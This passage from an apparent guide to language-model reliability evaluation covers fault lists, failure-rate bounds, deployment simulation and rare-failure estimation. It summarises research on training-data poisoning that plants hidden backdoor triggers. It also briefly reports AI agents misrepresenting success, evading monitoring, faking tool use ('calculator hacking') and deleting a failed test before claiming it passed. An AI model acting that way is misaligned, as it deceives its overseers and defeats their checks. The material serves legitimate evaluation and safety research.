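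Some failures are partly random and partly due to the input. In one of Kim and colleagues' problems, the model must work out what percentage of a dolphin's length a row of smaller fish adds up to. The answer is 319/1,276, or exactly 25%. Four of Qwen's first seven answers were wrong, all slightly below 25%, because the model approximated the division. The numbers in the problem make this error possible, and sampling determines whether it appears on a given run. In the 2004 vocabulary, this looks like an elusive fault.

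Humanity's First Exam shows how much a single try can miss in stronger models. It contains 544 easy questions, some with images, in families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. They scored 100% when one success in four attempts at a family was enough, so they could do these tasks, but not every time.

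The consistency score does not distinguish a fault from noise, because a model gets no credit for a family whether it always fails one variant or makes a single random error. The kind of question is a little more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text, so it is reasonable to suspect a fault in how the model handles images. We can infer little about ordinary use from the percentages, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

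Counting the wrong answers to each question over repeated runs shows more than the overall failure rate does. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about four decades of satellite images and ran 226 of the questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 76 wrong answers out of 678, and GPT-6 Sol gave 77. But 60 of Opus's wrong answers came from 20 questions that it got wrong all three times, while 48 of Sol's came from 16 such questions. The other wrong answers, 16 for Opus and 29 for Sol, were on questions that the model sometimes answered correctly.

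A similar difference appeared in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026). In one group of 25 solvable problems, GPT-6 Astra solved every problem in all three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them every time. After the first run, the two models' confidence intervals had overlapped.

Three runs are still too few to settle individual cases. A model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time will fail it three times in a row 51% of the time. Also, when a model gets a question wrong in every run, the answer key may be wrong. As a next step, evaluators can repeat a failing prompt perhaps 20 times, then change one feature at a time to see whether the failure goes away.

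By this standard, Qwen's unit conversion errors and Gemini's errors on 35 × 43 look like faults with activation patterns, because they recur across repeated answers and follow features of the problem that we can name. The fraction 2/7 is a good candidate for a fault, though its activation pattern is incomplete. Mixed results that share no feature look more like sampling noise, as do failures that disappear when the vote gets larger. Gemini's failures on the popcorn problem fit neither description, since many persist in a vote of 16 but do not cluster around one value. "Insufficiency" seems the better word for them.

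### Flaws that enter through training data

When researchers put a flaw into a model on purpose, they know its cause. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this with backdoors, which are trained behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

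Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size they tried, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The number of malicious examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

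The researchers cannot point to a wrong weight, but they know which documents caused the behaviour because they added them to the training data. The documents are a fault in the data, and what the model learned from them is a dormant fault in the weights. This dormant fault can have a very narrow activation pattern. In related experiments with a different backdoor, the models mostly behaved normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger, so an evaluation without the right trigger would pass the model.

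Reading a sample of the data would not help much either. If a reviewer read 100,000 random passages, each as long as a typical malicious document, from the largest training set, the chance of finding none of the 250 would be about 85%. (Scanners that search a finished model for triggers take a different route.)

Some flaws that enter a model through poisoned data may not last. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether a different flaw, a learned preference for one name over another, survived training on instructions. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less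 than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. An evaluator who suspects the data should therefore test the finished model rather than infer the flaw's strength from an earlier stage.

These experiments show that there is no reason to leave a suspected fault off the list just because the text that could cause it is a tiny share of the training data. They don't show that 250 old refund policies would teach a model the wrong time limit, since an outdated rule has no secret trigger and plenty of correct text on the web may contradict it.

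### Faults that developers have already found

An evaluator can take some entries from published studies of bug reports. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* identifies 34 types of fault from a manual examination of 385 reports and fixes, drawn from 13,602 in 40 software projects for building or running agents. Roughly 40% of the faults concerned the surrounding infrastructure, such as installation, incompatible software versions and error handling. The most common root cause was data in the wrong format for the component receiving it (28%), followed by changes in other software that the agent depended on (about 22%). In a survey of 145 developers, 84% said the list covered the faults they had encountered.

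A separate catalogue covers faults in the tools that models use. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software and data. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) analysed 833 reports of faults in programs that offer tools through this protocol. They use "fault" in the 2004 sense, and one of their examples is a setting that the program accepts but does not enforce. A program with this fault can start normally and appear to work. The 55 developers they surveyed had encountered an average of 20 of the taxonomy's 27 subcategories of fault.

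One of the silent failures in *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) occurred in serving software during a stress test. Two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a message and saved its own copy, and the copy saved later erased the other process's message. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation. Pandey and Singh noticed only because a separate test of how well models kept up a persona showed unexplained drops.

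Developers of agent software close a bug report by changing code, so these catalogues of repaired faults are unlikely to include a flaw that only the model's maker could remove by retraining. Pandey and Singh included a category for the model's own behaviour but could not fill it with cases that met their standard of evidence. The counts therefore reflect what developers noticed and could repair, and are a poor guide to how often each fault occurs in use. An evaluator can take entries for tools and software from the catalogues but has to work out most of the entries for weights and training data from failures, experiments and knowledge of the task.

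### Writing the fault list

A useful entry is specific enough to be wrong. It names a location, the input or condition that might activate the fault, the error that should follow, and the failure that someone outside the system would see. It also states what evidence would reveal the fault, preferably evidence that would look different if the suspicion were mistaken. Five entries for the illustrative refund assistant might read:

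| Location and suspected fault | Activation pattern | Expected error | Expected failure | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and weights: the model learned an outdated 30-day rule | A customer wants to return electronics between day 15 and day 30 | The model's working state treats the item as returnable | The assistant requests a refund that the shop does not owe | In otherwise identical conversations, the mistakes begin on day 15 and stop after day 30 |
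| Prompt: the software cuts the oldest text from long conversations, including the 14-day rule | The conversation exceeds the length limit | The text that reaches the model lacks the rule | The assistant tells the customer the wrong time limit | A log of the exact text sent to the model |
| Tools: the refund tool accepts a 14-day setting but never applies it | The model requests a refund after day 14 | The tool marks the request as valid | A request against the policy reaches the reviewers | The tool accepts a day-20 request that a tester sends to it directly |
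| Serving: two processes overwrite each other's copy of the conversation | A customer sends a second message before the first answer arrives | The stored conversation lacks the message that reported a defect | The assistant refuses to take back a defective item | Stored conversations differ from the messages received when many customers write at once |
| Specification: the 14 days run from purchase, even if delivery is late | The parcel arrives after day 14 | The assistant classes the return as too late | A customer never has a chance to return the item | Staff review refusals that involve late deliveries |

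The entry for the weights shows why the evidence needs its own column. Refunds on day 20 would fit either an outdated 30-day rule or a tendency to give in to any polite customer. Testing day 40 as well separates the two, because a model following the outdated rule would refuse the refund, while a generally lenient model would grant it. If the assistant grants a refund on day 40, the evaluator should rewrite the entry.

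A standard test of prompts and answers would miss some of the evidence. An automated grader that applies the written policy would pass every refusal in the specification entry. The serving fault may never appear if the tester sends one message at a time. The fault in the tool stays hidden as long as the model refuses late returns correctly, so it could survive years of testing and matter only when the shop switches to a worse model. This is a good reason to test the tool without the model.

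Precise activation patterns also make faults quicker to test for. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* links wrong times in agents to faulty date and time conversions, which suggests another entry for the list. Suppose the order tool records purchases in a time zone one hour behind the shop's. An order placed at half past midnight is then dated to the previous day, and the assistant refuses a return on the last permitted day. If 2% of orders are placed between midnight and 1 a.m., and 5% of conversations concern a return on the last day, both conditions occur together in 0.1% of conversations, or 200 a month. If all of these end in a refusal, they amount to ten times the shop's limit for serious failures. A random test of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no such case, whereas a tester with the entry on the list can write one in a minute.

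Other entries will have no activation pattern. The assistant may occasionally miscount the days, regardless of the dates or the kind of conversation. Inventing a narrow cause would mislead whoever has to fix the fault. It is better to call this an insufficiency and record the observed failure rate, along with the variations that made no difference. The shop can then treat the model as an unreliable component and have another part of the system count the days.

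## Measuring failure rates and bounding what was not seen

An evaluator can use a fault list to decide what to test first. The shop in the refund example also needs to know how often its assistant will fail overall, including through faults that nobody thought to list. An evaluator can estimate that rate by running the assistant on realistic conversations and counting the failures, even without knowing their causes. The result is harder to interpret when the count is zero.

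### Building an operational profile

A failure rate applies only to a particular mix of inputs, so the evaluator needs to define that mix, called the operational profile, before running any tests. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that when software has memory, a failure can depend on everything it has received so far, so an "input" may have to be a whole sequence of messages. For the refund assistant, it makes sense to treat a complete conversation as one input.

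Suppose the shop sorts its past conversations into three kinds, and the evaluator measures a failure rate for each. All the numbers are invented:

| Kind of conversation | Failure rate | Share in a normal month | Share after a big sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return within the time limit | 0.02% | 80% | 60% |
| Late return | 0.2% | 15% | 25% |
| Damaged or missing goods | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| All conversations | | 0.096% fail | 0.212% fail |

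At 200,000 conversations a month, the same assistant produces 192 failures in a normal month and 424 after a sale. A test set with equal numbers of each kind would give a failure rate of 0.41%, which is too high for both months.

The failure rate of ordinary software also depends on where it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. The table makes such a conversion, but it works only if the failure rate within each kind of conversation stays the same.

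The best source for a profile is the shop's own logs, sampled at random over a period long enough to include weekends, holidays and sales. If the product is new and has no logs, emails to customer service are a reasonable substitute, but people write differently to a machine, and some will try things on a chatbot that they would not try on staff. If an important kind of conversation is rare, the evaluator can oversample it and weight the results afterwards, as in the table.

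### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the assistant fails in a share p of conversations. The chance that n independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the refund assistant it gives:

| Clean conversations | 95% upper limit | Failures a month at that limit |
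|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 6 million | 0.00005% | 0.1 |

The last two rows match the shop's limits for serious and catastrophic failures. An evaluator who has seen 3,000 clean conversations can't rule out 200 serious failures a month, ten times the permitted number. An assistant with that many would still pass the test one time in 20, though this doesn't mean that 200 a month is likely. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/n, or 316 a month.

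*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three still allows a misgrading rate of up to about 0.11%.

Repeating test conversations can easily make the results less independent. If a tester runs 300 conversations ten times each, the 3,000 results come from only 300 draws from the operational profile. The repeats add no information about a fault that makes certain conversations fail every time, so the upper limit stays near 1%. They are still useful for failures that depend on how the model samples its output.

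The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n). After 3,000 conversations with no detected failures, that limit corresponds to 250 failures a month.

Sometimes the shop will want a separate limit for each type of failure, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold together. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard correction for M types as ln(M/0.05)/n. With 20 types, that is about 6/n, twice the limit for a single type. If M is set to the number of types that did not turn up in the test, the limits no longer hold with 95% confidence, because the test results then determine which types are counted.

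Colombi and colleagues also prove that when the list of types is open-ended, no useful limit of this kind can depend only on the size of the sample. Their alternative uses the pattern of types observed in the sample. The shop can avoid the problem if its grader meets the demanding requirement of recognising every kind of failure, known or not, because 3/n then limits the total.

### Rates too low for testing

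Some computer systems in civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

They asked what a spell of perfect operation tells an observer who starts with no opinion about the software. If the failure rate is constant and the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

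t₀/(t₀ + t)

If an observer starts with no strong belief about the software's reliability, then after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have already watched a billion, which is about 114,000 years on one machine. Somebody who starts with a strong belief that the software is good can reach that figure sooner, but most of their confidence then comes from the belief.

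The same formula applies to the refund assistant if we count conversations instead of hours. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the chance of getting through a month of 200,000 conversations without one is 3,000/203,000, or about 1.5%.

Finding and repairing faults during testing helps less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system whose developers dealt with faults as they caused failures. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was about 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain take longer to find, and removing one of them reduces the failure rate less.

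Adams's 1984 data on IBM software are the classic evidence that failure rates vary widely between faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite the data as showing that about a third of the faults in some large systems caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A tester with one machine would almost certainly never encounter a given fault this rare, but the owners of 10,000 machines would together encounter it about twice a year. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from fixing a fairly small number of defects that cause trouble often and are found early.

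The number of faults in a system can be almost unrelated to its failure rate. Removing a third of the faults might leave the rate practically unchanged if those faults rarely caused failures. A system can also have a good record while containing many dormant faults. For example, a thousand faults that each cause one error every 5,000 years on a given machine would together cause only one error every five years on that machine.

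In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini explain that the failure rate below which testing is useless depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They had never meant to set a fixed number, although others have credited them with one. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the test oracle mattered more.

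This applies even more to language models, because an evaluator can run thousands of conversations at once. Six million simulated refund conversations might be affordable, but nobody could read them all. The shop's definition of failure requires two members of staff to judge each suspected leak of a customer's details, so an automated filter has to choose which conversations they see. If the filter misses a leak, that conversation counts as a clean run.

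### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer that already has a model in service can take the operational profile from its users. OpenAI introduced this method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues present the full study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked random points in real conversations with the previous model, kept everything up to the user's latest message, and had the new model write the next answer. A grader model then checked the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad answers was the forecast, which they tested after the release by applying the same grading to real traffic.

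The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data.

OpenAI first compares how well two methods predicted the direction of change. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Challenging Prompts, a set of prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremist content. In those comparisons, this small test set recorded no failures for either model, although the real rate in use changed by factors of between 2.5 and 18.

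The advantage shrinks to 20 correct against 16 when we include all 27 cases. Counting only large changes is reasonable when judging the method afterwards, since the direction of a tiny change matters little. But an evaluator learns which changes were large only after the release, so they can't know in advance whether a forecast belongs to the group with 92% accuracy.

Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

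Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this assumption of no change, but the GPT-5.4 results did not support it. They froze the forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

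The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate in fact roughly tripled. Assuming no change would have produced a smaller error, a factor of about three.

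To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment. Since the model and the conversations were the same, differences from the real rates could come only from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the software generating the answers differed from the software used in deployment, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is the kind of doubt about test equipment that Littlewood and Strigini had in mind.

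OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so half of them missed by more than that. This is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one. It is less useful to a team with a strict limit on the failure rate, because a forecast just under the limit would not show that the true rate is also under it.

The conversations can also go out of date. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during that period, which makes the comparison less clear. Williams and colleagues now think it might be better to replay only the most recent conversations. When they replaced private logs with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is still useful for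 an outside auditor with no access to a developer's logs.

Another problem with replaying the refund assistant's conversations is that the new model might pay real refunds during the test. OpenAI faced the same problem with coding agents and had a second language model imitate the tools' replies. With no extra information, the imitation was easy to spot, and a judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services. The judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. The shop would need something similar, such as a copy of the order database from the day of each conversation.

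The method replays only the next answer. If the refund assistant wrongly agrees to a return and the customer then asks for three more, the replay stops before those requests. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that result may not hold for an assistant whose mistakes build on one another.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

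OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). A behaviour at the 1 in 200,000 threshold could therefore occur 12,500 times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to assess rarer failures by learning more from each test input. If the tester samples many answers to the same input, the share that fail estimates the input's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the failure. An input with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will usually look harmless in an ordinary test, but it is more worrying than one at 0.0001%.

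The forecast then takes four steps:

1. The evaluator estimates the elicitation probability p of every input in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Each p becomes a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier input. The two logarithms stretch the range between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so the scores have no ceiling.
3. The evaluator takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs at or above it.
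4. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n inputs, and exp(−exp(−score)) turns it back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, is the reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches one of a few standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this scale, though the line is only approximate and appears only far enough into the tail.

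An invented test of the refund assistant shows the arithmetic. Suppose the fitted line passes through an elicitation probability of 0.1% for the riskiest conversation in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000:

| Number of conversations | −log p | Score | Failure chance of the riskiest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
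| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 12.9% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of conversations multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is two thirds here. In a month of 200,000 conversations, the riskiest would have about a 16% chance of failing, although every tested conversation had a much lower chance.

Small risks matter as well as the largest one, because they add up across conversations. The chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If each of 200,000 conversations had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the shop would have an 86% chance of at least one failure that month. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, by drawing probabilities from the tested inputs and the extended line.

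To check the method, they generated large sets of inputs that tried to get Claude models to give forbidden answers, and used small parts of each set to forecast how risky the riskiest input in much larger parts would be. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 inputs for parts containing 10,000 to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some of the misses were very large. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was under 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 (2.4 on the same logarithmic scale).

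Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, and the bell curve did in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate it.

A second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the model two-option questions, such as whether to accept changes that would temporarily shut it down. The method's average error in forecasting the highest probability of the misaligned choice was 0.05. When no system prompt in the test set made that choice more likely than the alternative, an ordinary test would have found nothing. In those cases the error rose to 0.14, only modestly better than the 0.18 for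 the simpler bell-curve method.

Most of the first experiment measured the probability of one wording, which can be computed from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. Real failures can take many wordings, so an evaluator would normally have to sample hundreds of answers per input. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest input would fail more than half the time. All of these models are now old, but the dependence on ten inputs is a more lasting weakness, because an unlucky draw can change the line's slope.

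### Estimating a rare failure of a known kind

Several methods from 2026 address a different case, in which the evaluator already knows which failure to look for and has one or more prompts that might produce it, but the failure is too rare to count. Kim and colleagues' learned sampling, which searched templates for the numbers that cause mistakes, changes which inputs the model receives. Most of the newer methods keep the inputs and change how the model generates its answers.

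*Amplify, locate, estimate* is for failures that a developer has tried to train away. Reichherzer and colleagues compare the model before and after this training. For each possible next token, they combine the two models' probabilities:

log p_α = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Larger values push the model further in the direction that the training opposed, until the failure becomes common. The evaluator first scans values of α, without grading any answers, to find one at which the failure rate is high but has not yet levelled off. The evaluator then needs to grade only one batch of answers at that value.

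In the study's running example, Qwen3-8B has to complete a line of code so that it compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 completions failed. The method uses the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then extrapolates along that slope to the trained model at α = −1. Because the extrapolation covers a distance of 5.5, an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of about 1.7.

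In 37 of 41 test cases, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. It estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 using up to roughly 1,000 graded answers, while direct measurement can need hundreds of thousands. But the logarithm of the rate may not follow a straight line over such a wide range. The amplified model may also produce different versions of the failure than the trained model would. Outside testers who can only send prompts to the finished model can't use the method.

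*Weighted ensemble sampling* redistributes sampling effort without changing the model. Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by how likely they look to end in failure. They copy answers in the small groups that look likely to fail and drop some from the large ordinary groups, adjusting each answer's weight so that every group keeps its share of the total probability.

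Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look more likely than the rest to end in failure. The evaluator continues 500 copies drawn from those 10 and 500 drawn from the other 990. The first 500 copies together represent 1% of the probability, so each has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of them end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%. Directly sampling 1,000 answers would have produced about one failure, and quite possibly none.

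Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the evaluator sorts the answers, but poor sorting makes it noisier. For a very rare failure, most runs can give an estimate of zero while an occasional run gives one that is far too high, so the guarantee is less useful to an evaluator who can run the method only once. The method also estimates the failure rate for one fixed prompt at a time, and the evaluator needs control over generation and a way to score progress towards failure.

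The choice between such methods can depend on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on very small models for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods that searched for inputs that produce the event found none and returned an estimate of zero. Of the two leading methods, the less biased one generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The other tended to overestimate, but could do better when underestimates were penalized heavily. A shop worried about leaking customers' addresses might reasonably prefer this second method.

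### Certifying tasks with several steps

Some failures, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure without permission, require the agent to complete a series of steps. Agents rarely complete every step, so evaluators may start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and see whether it reaches that milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what an evaluator can conclude when the agent never reaches a milestone.

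The number of attempts that test results can cover depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose an agent makes no progress in ten tests at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants to certify with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. They support it for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps all its progress.

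The certificate assumes that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in use than it was from the prepared state. The tests do not check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of how this assumption can fail that closely resembles a dormant fault. Suppose a hidden condition, present in 1% of runs, lets the agent pass both milestones of a two-step task. Tests of each milestone in fresh runs would show a 1% chance of success. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% chance of completing the whole task in two attempts, but the true chance is 1% because both steps depend on the same condition.

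### Combining results across kinds of use

The estimators for single prompts don't measure the shop's overall failure rate. HIP-LLM, the method proposed by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, comes closer. It divides use into broad domains, such as law and coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for the others in the same domain, but the method treats the broad domains as independent. It then combines the estimates using weights from the operational profile, much as in the table of refund conversations.

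HIP-LLM is Bayesian, so it combines the test results with a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believed before testing. Because people can disagree about the prior, it uses a set of priors and reports the resulting range. For example, after 3,000 clean refund conversations, two common priors meant to express little knowledge give expected failure rates of 0.017% and 0.033%, or 33 and 67 failures a month. Since the data are the same, the gap shows how much the answer still depends on the prior. Both figures are below the limit of 200 from the rule of three because they are averages, not upper limits.

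The method can also estimate the chance that a series of future tasks will all succeed, which is often what a user cares about. At a failure rate of 0.05%, the chance that the next 1,000 conversations all go well is about 61%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to independent tasks in fresh sessions, and exclude long conversations and agents whose steps depend on one another. The method would suit the refund assistant if we treat each conversation as one task and the assistant keeps no memory between customers.

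The methods therefore answer different questions, and each leans on something that the evaluator has to justify separately:

| Method | What it estimates | What the evaluator needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | An upper limit on the failure rate | Clean, independent runs | The runs follow the operational profile and the grader misses nothing |
| Deployment simulation | The rate of each listed misbehaviour | Recent conversations with an earlier model | The simulated environment behaves like the real one |
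| Elicitation probabilities | The failure chance of the riskiest inputs | Many answers to each input, or the model's own probabilities | The tail continues in a straight line |
| Amplify, locate, estimate | The rate of one failure on given prompts | The models before and after training | The slope holds all the way back to the trained model |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | The rate of one failure on a fixed prompt | Control over generation | Unfinished answers give some sign of what is coming |
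| Milestone certificates | The chance that an agent completes a task | Prepared starting states | The agent does no better in use than from those states |
| HIP-LLM | Failure rates by kind of use, and the chance of clean future runs | Test results, a profile and a set of priors | Tasks are independent |

### Inputs that the sample could not contain

All of these methods learn about the model from the inputs or starting states people give it. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more inputs, but from the same distribution. Amplification makes a failure more common on the chosen prompts but does not supply new prompts. A weighted ensemble explores unlikely answers to a fixed prompt.

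Suppose two versions of the refund assistant differ only in one fault, which makes the second version refuse every return of a Christmas gift. The evaluator tests both on conversations from March to June, none of which mention Christmas. The two versions behave identically on these conversations, so any difference between their estimated failure rates comes from chance, no matter how many such conversations the evaluator uses.

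We can still put a limit on the damage if we know how much of the future use is new. Let u be the share of conversations that belong to kinds the sample could not contain. In the worst case all of them fail, so after n clean conversations:

failure rate ≤ u + (1 − u) × 3/n

Suppose the shop has 30,000 conversations from the spring with no serious failures, enough to put the upper bound within its limit of 20 a month. If 2% of December's conversations are about Christmas gifts and none of the spring ones were, the spring sample can't rule out that every gift conversation fails. The upper bound for December is then 2.01%, or about 4,020 failures. Another million spring conversations would lower that bound by fewer than 20 failures.

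## Searching for inputs that activate a dormant fault

An evaluator who suspects that the refund assistant mishandles Christmas gifts can check in March by writing a conversation about one and seeing how the assistant responds. In a fault-directed search like this, the evaluator chooses inputs because they might activate a particular fault, even if customers rarely send them.

### Why a search does not give a failure rate

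An evaluator searches for failures to show that a fault exists, and samples expected use at random to estimate how often the assistant fails. Suppose the evaluator writes 50 gift conversations and the assistant fails in 40 of them. That 80% depends on which conversations the evaluator chose to write. To estimate the failure rate in actual use, the evaluator also has to know how often customers write about gifts. If 2% of December's conversations concern gifts and the 50 test conversations resemble them, the fault would cause failures in about 1.6% of that month's conversations, or 3,200. If the evaluator deliberately made the test conversations awkward, the true figure would probably be lower.

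A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the rule of three applies only to random draws from the operational profile.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them and of evading monitoring in another 2% or so. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The percentages estimate rates for the people whose sessions Zhang examined. Someone who set out to provoke the same behaviour might have collected many more examples without learning how common it is.

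Evaluators can convert search results into failure rates if they have data from earlier models. Williams and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. They fitted a line relating earlier models' scores on these prompts to the same models' failure rates in real use, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rates. Replaying ordinary conversations did modestly better, giving the more accurate forecast in six of nine categories.

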